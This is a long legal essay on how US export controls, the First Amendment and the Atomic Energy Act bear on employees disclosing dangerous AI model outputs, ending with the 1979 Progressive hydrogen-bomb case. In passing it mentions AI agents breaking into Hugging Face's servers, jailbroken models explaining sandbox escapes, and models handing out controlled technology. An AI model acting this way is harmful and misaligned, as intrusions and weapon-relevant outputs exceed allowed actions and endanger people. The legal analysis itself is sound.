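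One lawful way to publish such data is to ask the responsible agency to approve it for public release. Under the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, approved data is exempt from licensing even before anyone publishes it. This exemption also applies to countries that most of the section's other exemptions do not cover. But the procedure is unlikely to suit an employee who wants to expose a failure quickly, and perhaps without the company's knowledge.

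### Private reports

The exclusion for published information does not cover a private report to one person, because such a report does not make the information public. An employee who gives a controlled transcript to an American official or reporter in the United States does not need an exclusion, because the handover is not an export. Giving the transcript to a foreign regulator requires a licence or an exception such as GOV.

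Under section 734.7 of the EAR, a manuscript, dataset or "other representation of knowledge" also counts as published when someone submits it to "domestic or foreign" editors or reviewers of journals, magazines or newspapers, intending it to become public if accepted. An employee could therefore argue that sending a transcript to a newspaper editor in Berlin for publication already counts as publishing it. The same provision covers submissions to researchers who conduct fundamental research and to organisers of open conferences.

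The argument depends on whether the employee wants the newspaper to publish the controlled information. Sources often give reporters documents as background and ask them not to print the details. In that case the provision doesn't apply, because the employee doesn't intend the information to become public. A promise to keep the dangerous pages confidential, which most people would consider responsible, could turn an exempt submission into an unlicensed export. The text also lists editors and reviewers but not reporters, and BIS's guidance discusses only scientific papers.

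The ITAR's current list of ways information can enter the public domain does not include submitting a manuscript. The State Department's 2015 proposal would have added submissions to editors and conference organisers, but it would also have required prior approval. A US person currently needs a licence or an exemption to disclose technical data to a foreign person by any means, including a conversation at a foreign embassy. Sending a manuscript containing technical data to a foreign editor in Berlin is therefore a violation unless the data is already in the public domain or a licence or exemption covers the disclosure.

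### The carve-out for vulnerability disclosure

Export law has no general exception for safety reports. The closest provisions are two cybersecurity exemptions that resulted from a dispute over spyware.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools connected with "intrusion software". Companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them against dissidents. Intrusion software is specially designed or modified to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside. The controls cover the systems and software that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

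BIS proposed a US version in 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. To explain a newly found flaw, a researcher often has to show how someone could exploit it, and that explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software. Google warned that it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to continue its ordinary security work. BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the government's reaction to the Fable 5 jailbreak, advised the American delegation.

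In 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted both exemptions in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. Vulnerability disclosure covers reports to the people who fix a vulnerability or coordinate the fix. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for handling it. Neither exemption depends on the recipient's nationality.

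Most AI jailbreaks probably don't need the exemption. A typical jailbreak is ordinary text that persuades a model to answer a question it should refuse. It is doubtful that such text is "software", and the protective measures in the definition of intrusion software are things like sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted part of a computer. A model's training to refuse requests is a different kind of protection. If the text falls outside the definition, the controls do not apply to an explanation of how it works.

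The exemption matters when a jailbreak produces material for hacking. Suppose a jailbroken model explains how to develop a program that breaks out of a browser's sandbox and takes over the computer. An employee could send that explanation to the browser's maintainers in Norway under the exemption, because they can repair the browser. The exemption less clearly covers sending it to the AI company's own security team, because it is unclear whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability".

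Disclosures about an escaped AI agent fit better under cyber incident response. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, telling Hugging Face's security staff how the agents got in would be a fairly clear case, even if some staff were in Paris.

The exemptions do little for whistleblowing in the usual sense because they do not cover reports to journalists or most regulators, although a government body that coordinates fixes could qualify. The purpose of the report must also be remediation. An employee who goes outside because managers refuse to fix a flaw may want it fixed, but may equally want the public to know about the refusal, and the exemptions cover only the first aim. They also do not apply to biological or chemical technology or to ITAR data, so they would not cover a jailbreak report that included the model's recipe for a toxin.

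The exemptions cover technology but not the restricted tools themselves. The 2021 rule created Licence Exception ACE for those tools, permitting exports to many destinations. An employee could probably use ACE to send a hacking tool written by a model to the UK AI Security Institute, an export that GOV does not allow. ACE does not apply if the sender has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

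### Bernstein, Junger and Defense Distributed

Even where the regulations require a licence, the First Amendment may bar the government from enforcing that requirement against speech. Making someone get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the ITAR were unconstitutional to the extent that they restrained private scientists from disclosing ideas about cryptography. Three later lawsuits tested how far that reasoning extends to computer files.

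In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him that the source code was a munition and needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to discuss it at conferences, and a federal district court ruled for him. Meanwhile the government moved most encryption software from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but the guidance that let scientists publish other technology freely, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), did not apply to that software.

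In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no court review. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. A district judge dismissed the case in 2003, after the government indicated that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

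*Bernstein* binds no court, as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*. The appeal panel ruled only on source code and left open whether object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is speech. Mark and Scher incorrectly describe the appeal as deciding that object code is not speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but needed one for an electronic version containing the same programs. A district court upheld the rules because it considered source code mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming.

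This is still binding law in those four states, but it is a limited victory. The Sixth Circuit also said courts should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest in restricting it. It did not decide whether export licensing was constitutional, and returned the case to the district court to consider the relaxed rules. BIS still distinguishes paper from computer files, exempting encryption source code in a printed book but not the same code on a disk.

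In *Defense Distributed*, a Texas company had posted files that let a 3D printer make the parts of a plastic pistol. In May 2013, after about 100,000 downloads, the State Department told the company to take the files down while the department considered whether they were ITAR technical data. The company complied, and sued two years later. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit. Two of the three judges thought the possible harm to national security would be permanent, because nobody could recall the files once they were online, whereas the harm to the company's speech would be temporary. They did not decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment. The third judge thought it was plainly a prior restraint.

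No court settled that question in the original case. The Trump administration agreed in 2018 to let the company publish, but several states sued and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on administrative-law grounds. In 2020 the government transferred control of the files to Commerce, and BIS wrote the exception that keeps them subject to the EAR even after someone posts them. The exception covers only machine-ready files, so it does not apply to a written explanation of how the gun works.

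The three cases are fairly encouraging for text about a model. A description of a failed test or of how a jailbreak works is written for people, so it has a stronger claim to protection than source code, which the courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated as speech partly because people can read it. The government might still be able to impose a narrow restriction on a recipe for a weapon, but it would have to justify that restriction.

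Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, and the main use of weights is to make a computer do something, so they are closer to object code or a file for making a gun. Researchers could answer that they publish weights so that others can check and study their work, as scientists do with data. That argument is more convincing for a small research model than for a frontier model that a company has kept private. BIS could also write a rule, as it did for gun files, that keeps weights controlled even after someone posts them.

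An employee who leaks would also be in a different position from all three plaintiffs. Bernstein, Junger and Wilson's company wanted to publish material that only the export rules restricted, and they asked courts to remove that restriction. A whistleblower may be disclosing an employer's secrets, and would most likely raise the First Amendment only after the government had brought a case. Asking a court first might not help much either, since in *Defense Distributed* the restriction stayed in place for years while the judges put off the constitutional question.

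## Penalties for unlicensed disclosure and the missing whistleblower exception

An employee who sends a controlled transcript to a foreign expert without a required licence can face criminal or civil penalties. A wilful violation is a crime. For some civil penalties, the government doesn't have to prove that the employee knew anything was wrong.

Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, sets the penalties for breaking the EAR. Section 2778 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, part of the Arms Export Control Act, sets those for the ITAR. The current maximums for each violation are:

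| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful crime | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Civil violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

The civil figures are higher than those in the statutes because agencies adjust them for inflation. The EAR figure comes from the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, and the ITAR figure from a State Department rule in the Federal Register. Both date from 2025 but still apply, because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data for the 2026 adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts.

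An employee who sends one transcript to three foreign experts could face three charges. A leaked transcript usually has no price, so the civil limit for each charge is probably the fixed sum. For model weights, the government might argue that the transaction is worth as much as the model.

After a conviction, Commerce can also bar the person from exporting for up to ten years. According to BIS's summary of the U.S. Code penalties, a person under such an order may not take part in any way in a transaction subject to the EAR, and others break the law if they take part in an export transaction with that person. That could make it very hard to work at an AI company with foreign staff and customers. Commerce can impose the same bar after a conviction under the ITAR or the main sections of the Espionage Act.

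### Civil penalties without fault

FedEx challenged BIS's power to punish unknowing violations and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on a US list of restricted recipients. FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that nobody can aid or abet a violation without knowing about it.

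The court noted that Congress required wilfulness for crimes and knowledge or intent for certain other violations, such as those under General Prohibition Ten, but set no such requirement for causing or aiding a violation. In a 1993 case about Iran Air, the same court had already accepted liability without fault for causing a violation. An employee who emails a transcript to Toronto, believing that nothing in it is controlled, could therefore owe a civil penalty.

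The Export Control Reform Act excludes most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the judges in the FedEx case asked only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Their ruling does not establish that BIS has the best reading of the statute, but an employee who sued over the same interpretation would probably face the same limited review.

Under guidelines that the D.C. Circuit quotes, BIS often sends only a warning letter or takes no action when an isolated violation results from a good-faith misreading of the rules or simple carelessness. Penalties rise if the person acted recklessly, broke the rules repeatedly or had notice that the conduct was illegal. An employee who misjudged one paragraph of a transcript would have a fair claim to leniency, unless they had ignored a warning from the company's export lawyers.

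The ITAR's civil penalty provision does not mention wilfulness either.

### The professor and the drone project

Prosecutors must prove wilfulness to convict someone under either statute. The leading case involving scientific information is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011).

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee who specialised in plasma, or electrically charged gas. In 2004 the US Air Force hired a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones. Roth part-owned the company and worked on the project as a consultant. He brought in one of his graduate students, Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. The company at first kept Dai away from the controlled data, but Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports. Roth then proposed replacing Dai with an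 Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, who had already had access to the test equipment.

Roth had plenty of warning. He knew that export controls would apply because of the type of Air Force funding, and he signed a subcontract acknowledging them. He told the university's export control officer that the subject of the research was in the public domain, but she concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the current phase abroad. His business partner got him to promise that he wouldn't.

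In May 2006 Roth flew to China to give lectures. He took a weekly report on paper, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop holding a related proposal marked as export-controlled. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of illegal exports, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

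On appeal, Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. Most other appeals courts that had considered the question agreed, although the Eighth Circuit appeared to require knowledge of the list in a 1987 case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's case.

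The trial judge had told the jury that a mistake, or a "good faith belief that the conduct was lawful", was not wilful. This protects an employee who sincerely but wrongly thinks that a transcript is uncontrolled, but not one who thinks that sending it is illegal but that the public needs to know. Although *Roth* was an ITAR case, the EAR offence also uses the word "willfully", and courts would probably interpret it similarly.

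The export control officer's warning shows why whistleblowers face an awkward choice about whether to seek legal advice. Asking a lawyer whether a transcript is controlled is the sensible way to avoid a violation, and advice that it is uncontrolled would be good evidence that the employee honestly believed so. But if the lawyer says it is controlled, an employee who sends it anyway will find it much harder to claim a mistake.

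Criminal cases under the Arms Export Control Act are uncommon. TRAC's *Control of arms exports and imports*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, lists four prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 through March. That total includes cases about goods as well as information, and may omit cases in which another offence was the main charge.

### No defence of public interest

Roth was not trying to expose a danger, but section 4819 contains no exception for someone who is. The exceptions in its list of offences concern authorisation from the government, not the person's reasons. The criminal provision of the Arms Export Control Act has no defence for acting in the public interest either. (The Atomic Energy Act has separate penalties for Restricted Data.)

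Motive could still influence whether a prosecutor brings charges or what sentence a judge imposes. For civil penalties, section 4819 lets Commerce consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and their cooperation in reporting the violation. These factors can reduce a penalty, but they do not make the unlicensed disclosure lawful.

An employee might also argue necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court said this defence fails if the person had a reasonable, legal alternative. Handing the transcript to a US official in Washington is not an export, so prosecutors could argue that the employee had such an alternative. The employee would have to explain why that option was inadequate, perhaps because officials had already ignored the warning and the danger was immediate.

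The best-known prosecutions of people who said they were exposing government wrongdoing, including those of Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden, relied mainly on the Espionage Act, so these cases provide little guidance on how a court would treat a similar disclosure under export law.

Section 4819 also forbids soliciting a violation, so a researcher in Berlin who emails an employee to ask for a controlled transcript could be accused of an offence. So could a reporter, though the First Amendment would give the reporter a stronger defence.

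### Self-disclosure, tips and the Treasury programme

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS in the hope of a lower penalty. BIS gives the company credit only if senior management authorised the report and it arrives before the government learns the same information elsewhere. An employee's private report therefore does not count as the company's self-disclosure, and might make the company ineligible for credit. A company that expects an employee to go to BIS has a reason to report the violation first.

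Individuals can also report their own violations, but historically they got less in return. McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR EAR or OFAC Regulations Mistake or Willful Act* (2014) described a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting companies that made complete voluntary disclosures. The policy did not cover individuals. The department has since revised the policy, but an employee who confesses to an unlicensed disclosure still gives the government evidence against themselves.

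BIS takes tips about other people's violations by telephone and through an online form. It has no reward programme of its own, but the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network has one that, since December 2022, has covered violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The programme pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, if they exceed $1 million.

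That statute used to support the EAR whenever Congress let the older export laws lapse. Since 2018 the EAR have had their own permanent statute, so the Treasury programme does not directly cover an ordinary EAR violation. But the programme can also pay an award for a related case that another agency, which could be BIS, brings using the same information. Suppose an employee reports that a company's model has been giving controlled technology to customers in Iran. This may violate both sanctions and the EAR, so the employee might qualify for an award. The employee probably would not qualify if the customers were in China and not under sanctions.

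### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would fill this gap by creating a reward programme for reports of EAR violations. Its title and findings refer to smuggled AI chips, but the programme would cover violations involving any item, including technology, and would be open to foreign citizens. Bills written specifically for AI whistleblowers address safety risks more directly.

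An employee could report through a secure website or anonymously through a lawyer. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. If the report led to a fine, Commerce could pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the amount it collected.

The bill would generally rule out an award for information obtained by means that violate federal or state criminal law. It would also exclude some compliance staff and auditors. However, its three exceptions apply to all of these exclusions, including the one for crime. A whistleblower could still receive an award if:

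- they reasonably believed that telling Commerce was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm;
- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation; or
- at least 120 days had passed since they gave the information to their supervisor or to certain senior officers, such as the chief compliance officer.

The first exception covers financial harm but not injury or death. An employee who illegally took files to stop a model from helping customers make a toxin would have to show a financial loss or rely on one of the other two exceptions.

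Separately from its awards, the bill would forbid employers from dismissing, demoting or harassing a whistleblower because of "a lawful act" in reporting a violation or helping an investigation. A whistleblower who won in court would get their job back, with double back pay and legal costs. The three exceptions do not apply to this protection, so a person who obtained information illegally might qualify for an award and still lose a case over their dismissal.

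The bill protects reports to an employer, but it defines a "whistleblower" as someone who gives information to Commerce. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a similar definition in a financial law excluded an employee who had complained only inside the company. If courts read this bill the same way, an engineer fired after warning a manager but before contacting Commerce would not be protected.

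The bill would do little for most safety disclosures. A failed safety test is not an export violation, so an employee who reported one to Commerce would not be a whistleblower under the bill. An employee would qualify more easily by reporting a transcript that showed the model giving controlled technology to a foreign customer, because that would be a possible violation of the EAR. The programme would not cover reports of ITAR violations, since the bill amends only the Export Control Reform Act.

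The bill would also leave the offences in section 4819 unchanged. It would protect an employee who gave the transcript to Commerce in Washington, but sending the same pages to an expert in Paris could still be an unlicensed export, and therefore not "a lawful act". The bill does not give immunity to an employee who took part in the violation they report.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). To become law, it would also need to pass the House and get the president's signature, unless Congress included its text in another bill, such as the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Until Congress enacts the whistleblower provisions,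 an employee who reports an EAR violation cannot rely on them for a reward or for protection from dismissal.

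## Born-secret nuclear information and the 1979 Progressive case

Giving a transcript to another American in the United States is not an export, but it can still be a crime under the Atomic Energy Act if the transcript contains Restricted Data. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of the history *Security Classification of Information*, the government has sued an unwilling private party over Restricted Data only once, in the 1979 case about *The Progressive* magazine.

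### The 1946 and 1954 Acts

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started urging colleagues to withhold results on fission. By June 1940 a scientific committee was reviewing American papers on the subject before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

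The first draft of Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on the atomic programme. The Act they passed that August restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power.

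Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, when American companies wanted to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act made information easier to release but left the definition of Restricted Data almost as broad. It also added weapon design to the definition, which the 1946 version had not mentioned. The current definition is in section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

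Because the definition is so broad, the law depends on officials to release harmless information. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Department, which now has the Atomic Energy Commission's role, must declassify data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if it would not adversely affect security at all. If the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense departments decide together, and the president settles any disagreement.

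The two departments can also reclassify such data as Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but military staff can see it with an ordinary military clearance. Officials can similarly remove information about other countries' nuclear programmes from the Restricted Data category, by agreement with the Director of National Intelligence. They can later return weapon design information to that category.

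The EAR stop controlling most technology once somebody publishes it. The Atomic Energy Act's declassification rules make no exception for published information, so a fact about weapon design can remain Restricted Data even after a newspaper prints it.

### Offences and injunctions

The main offence, in section 2274 of the U.S. Code, has two versions. A person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data in that way, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine. The Code also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Until 1969, the intentional offence could carry the death penalty.

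People who publish a warning rarely intend to harm their country, so the version based on "reason to believe" is the greater risk for them. Such a reason is also hard to rule out when the warning goes to the general public, which includes foreign governments.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* creates a separate offence for current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' employees. They break the law if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, and know or have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Prosecutors do not have to show any expected injury to the United States. Because the section covers contractors of any federal agency, read literally it could apply to an engineer at an AI company that sells software to the government, even if the contract has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

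The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person who "is about to engage" in a violation, before they communicate anything. The government used this power against *The Progressive*.

### Does the Act cover private work?

The case for born secrecy rests partly on the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which uses the words "all data" and does not mention who produced or owns the information. It also rests on the fact that the Act provides for declassification but not for an initial decision to classify. Quist, who accepts this reading, points out the odd consequence that someone without a clearance could work out Restricted Data alone and then have no right to keep it. The Act does not forbid them to work it out, but it does forbid them to pass it on to unauthorised people.

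DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) dispute this in *Born Secret*. The four physicists worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds, and gave evidence for the magazine. They think it far from clear that the Constitution allows the government to classify privately produced information. They also see no security reason to restrict what a person deduces from public facts, since a foreign scientist could deduce the same thing.

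The Act gives them some support. It requires officials to keep Restricted Data under "continuous review", which they cannot do for ideas in a private notebook, and it makes the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" part of national policy. But these are general aims, and the Act's definition of Restricted Data uses the plain phrase "all data".

For three decades no court had to choose between the readings, because private parties complied with the government's requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four did.

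### How Morland found the "secret"

*The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 40,000 copies. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken only a few science courses at university. He and the editors believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show that the most famous nuclear secret was not really secret.

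Morland spent about six months on the research, interviewing Energy Department officials, visiting weapons factories and museums, and reading the Congressional Record. Morland (1999), in *The Holocaust Bomb*, recalls finding an important clue in two encyclopaedias. Their articles on the hydrogen bomb were by Bethe and Edward Teller, who had both worked on the original design. The text was vague and the captions were misleading, but the drawings showed the general layout correctly. Morland filled in the rest by asking questions and guessing.

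The editors sent drafts to several outside reviewers. A graduate student passed one to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and then gave the draft to the Energy Department. On February 27, 1979, Day also sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. The next day Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily banned publication, remarking that he would want to "think a long hard time" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article.

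### Warren's ruling

Warren's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), relied on two Supreme Court cases to decide whether the government had overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court suggested that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have allowed a restraint only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

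The government's lawyers accepted that some of Morland's facts were public. They argued that the article also contained a core of unpublished information, and that public facts can become secret when someone combines them in a sufficiently dangerous way. Three cabinet secretaries supported the claim that publication would be harmful. Bethe, whose article the government had censored in 1950, gave evidence that the public literature did not contain the design concepts Morland described.

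Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public, and that separating the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones had taken skill. He did not think anyone could build a bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. But only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

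Warren distinguished this case from the Pentagon Papers case in three ways. The Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had not shown that publishing them threatened much beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. Here there was such a statute, and Warren held that its phrase "communicates, transmits, or discloses" includes printing something in a magazine. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

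The judge seems to have decided the case by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that publishing the technical passages was like publishing troop movements in wartime.

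Warren was uncomfortable with the result. He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, to help the two sides agree on cuts, but the sides did not reach a settlement.

### A trial behind closed doors

The defendants could not follow much of their own case. The government filed secret affidavits explaining how the bomb worked, and the defence lawyers needed security clearances to read them. Morland and the two editors refused clearances because they thought accepting them would silence them permanently. They also agreed not to ask their lawyers too much about the secret hearings.

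Morland had misunderstood one of the three concepts the government considered secret. His lawyers learned this from the secret evidence, but he did not find out until the case was over. The government argued that a foreign designer could easily correct the mistake. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who gave evidence for the magazine, replied that no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described. Morland believes that even a completely wrong account could be Restricted Data, because the definition covers data "concerning" weapon design and does not require accuracy.

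The court also ordered Morland to name everyone who had received a copy of the article. He had given copies to friends and peace activists, and the FBI then contacted people on his list. If a source shares a disputed document widely before publication, the recipients could be named and contacted in the same way.

### Library shelves and the Hansen letter

On May 7, 1979, Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report called UCRL-4725 on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. It was a 1956 progress report on hydrogen bomb work at Livermore. The government had declassified it by mistake in 1975. Rotow sent copies to journalists around the country.

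The magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the injunction. The government replied that the declassification was an accident, that it was retrieving the copies, and that the report was fragmentary and hard to understand. Warren refused. Justia's *1979 Western District of Wisconsin US Federal District Court Case Law* lists a second ruling in the case on June 15. The Supreme Court and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, both declined to speed up the appeal.

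DeVolpi and his three co-authors noticed that the government's public affidavits in the lawsuit confirmed that Morland's description was essentially correct, which no outsider could otherwise have known. They wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain about this breach of security. After five or six weeks his committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it, even though it was a complaint to Congress. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, published the letter anyway.

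The publication of a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the case. As a hobby, Hansen ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. He sent the entries to the Energy Department, and the first one it classified would win. In the letter, addressed to Senator Charles Percy, Hansen set out his own design and asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter and got a court order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16.

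The government then dropped its case, arguing that the secret was out, though by then it had other reasons to want to stop. DeVolpi and colleagues report that at the appeal hearing a few days earlier, its lawyers had moved away from the Pentagon Papers standard and argued instead that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), is dated October 1 and consists of the word "dismissed".

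*The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in November, about six months late. In December it published a correction of Morland's mistake. Morland had worked out the correction partly from UCRL-4725, a document Rotow found only because of the lawsuit. The Justice Department investigated possible crimes but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the *Progressive* and *Daily Californian* cases.

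### Was Warren right?

Warren's best argument is that wrongly allowing publication would have been far worse than wrongly delaying it, because nobody can take back a published weapon design, but a magazine can print a delayed article later. Two of the three appeal judges in *Defense Distributed* reasoned similarly about the gun files. Warren's order was also narrow, since it blocked only the technical passages of Morland's article.

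Some of the magazine's supporters had similar doubts about those passages. The four Argonne physicists, who reviewed a draft before the lawsuit, all thought Morland could have made his case against secrecy with much less detail, and they admitted that a couple of his concepts were new to them. One of them, George Stanford, warned Day that the article might encourage research that would not otherwise happen. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, also urged the magazine to hold back.

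The ruling is weaker on the legal test. Warren found that the article "could" shorten the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb. A few paragraphs later he found that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, without explaining the change from possible to certain harm. The harm was also less immediate than the sinking of a troop ship, which can happen the day after a newspaper prints its route, because building a hydrogen bomb takes years and, in the Argonne group's estimate, billions of dollars. If a small chance of enormous harm justifies a restraint, the government could restrain almost any publication by describing a bad enough disaster.

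Warren also relied heavily on experts whose claims he could not easily check. He considered appointing an independent panel to advise him on the danger but decided it would only add more opinions. His finding that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in print closely follows a sentence in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's 1979 printing of affidavits from both sides. Judges often borrow wording from the winning side, so the similarity does not prove that he failed to think about the finding. However, the discovery at Los Alamos six weeks later made the finding look much less secure.

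Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that once Warren had decided the information was harmful, he took it almost for granted that the editors had "reason to believe" it would cause harm. This is a fair criticism, although Warren also recorded that officials had telephoned and visited the editors to tell them that publication would injure the United States. If an official's opinion is enough to give a person "reason to believe", the government can supply that part of the offence itself by telling anyone who plans to publish a warning that it would cause harm.

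Later events only moderately support the magazine's position. Morland points out that more than twenty years after the article, there were still only five acknowledged thermonuclear powers. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, but far more information was public by then. The article apparently did not cause the rapid spread of hydrogen bombs that officials feared. This does not show that the risk was negligible in 1979, since a country also needs materials, money and a reason to build the bomb.

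Readers probably did not need the technical passages, as Warren concluded, but he probably erred in finding that the government had met the Pentagon Papers standard.

### What the case settled

The case settled very little. A preliminary injunction requires a judge to decide only who is likely to win, and Warren concluded that publication "would likely" violate the Act. He held that the Act was constitutional as applied to the magazine, but no higher court reviewed that conclusion. Lawyers can cite a district judge's ruling, and other judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion still provides precedent, which is true only in this sense.

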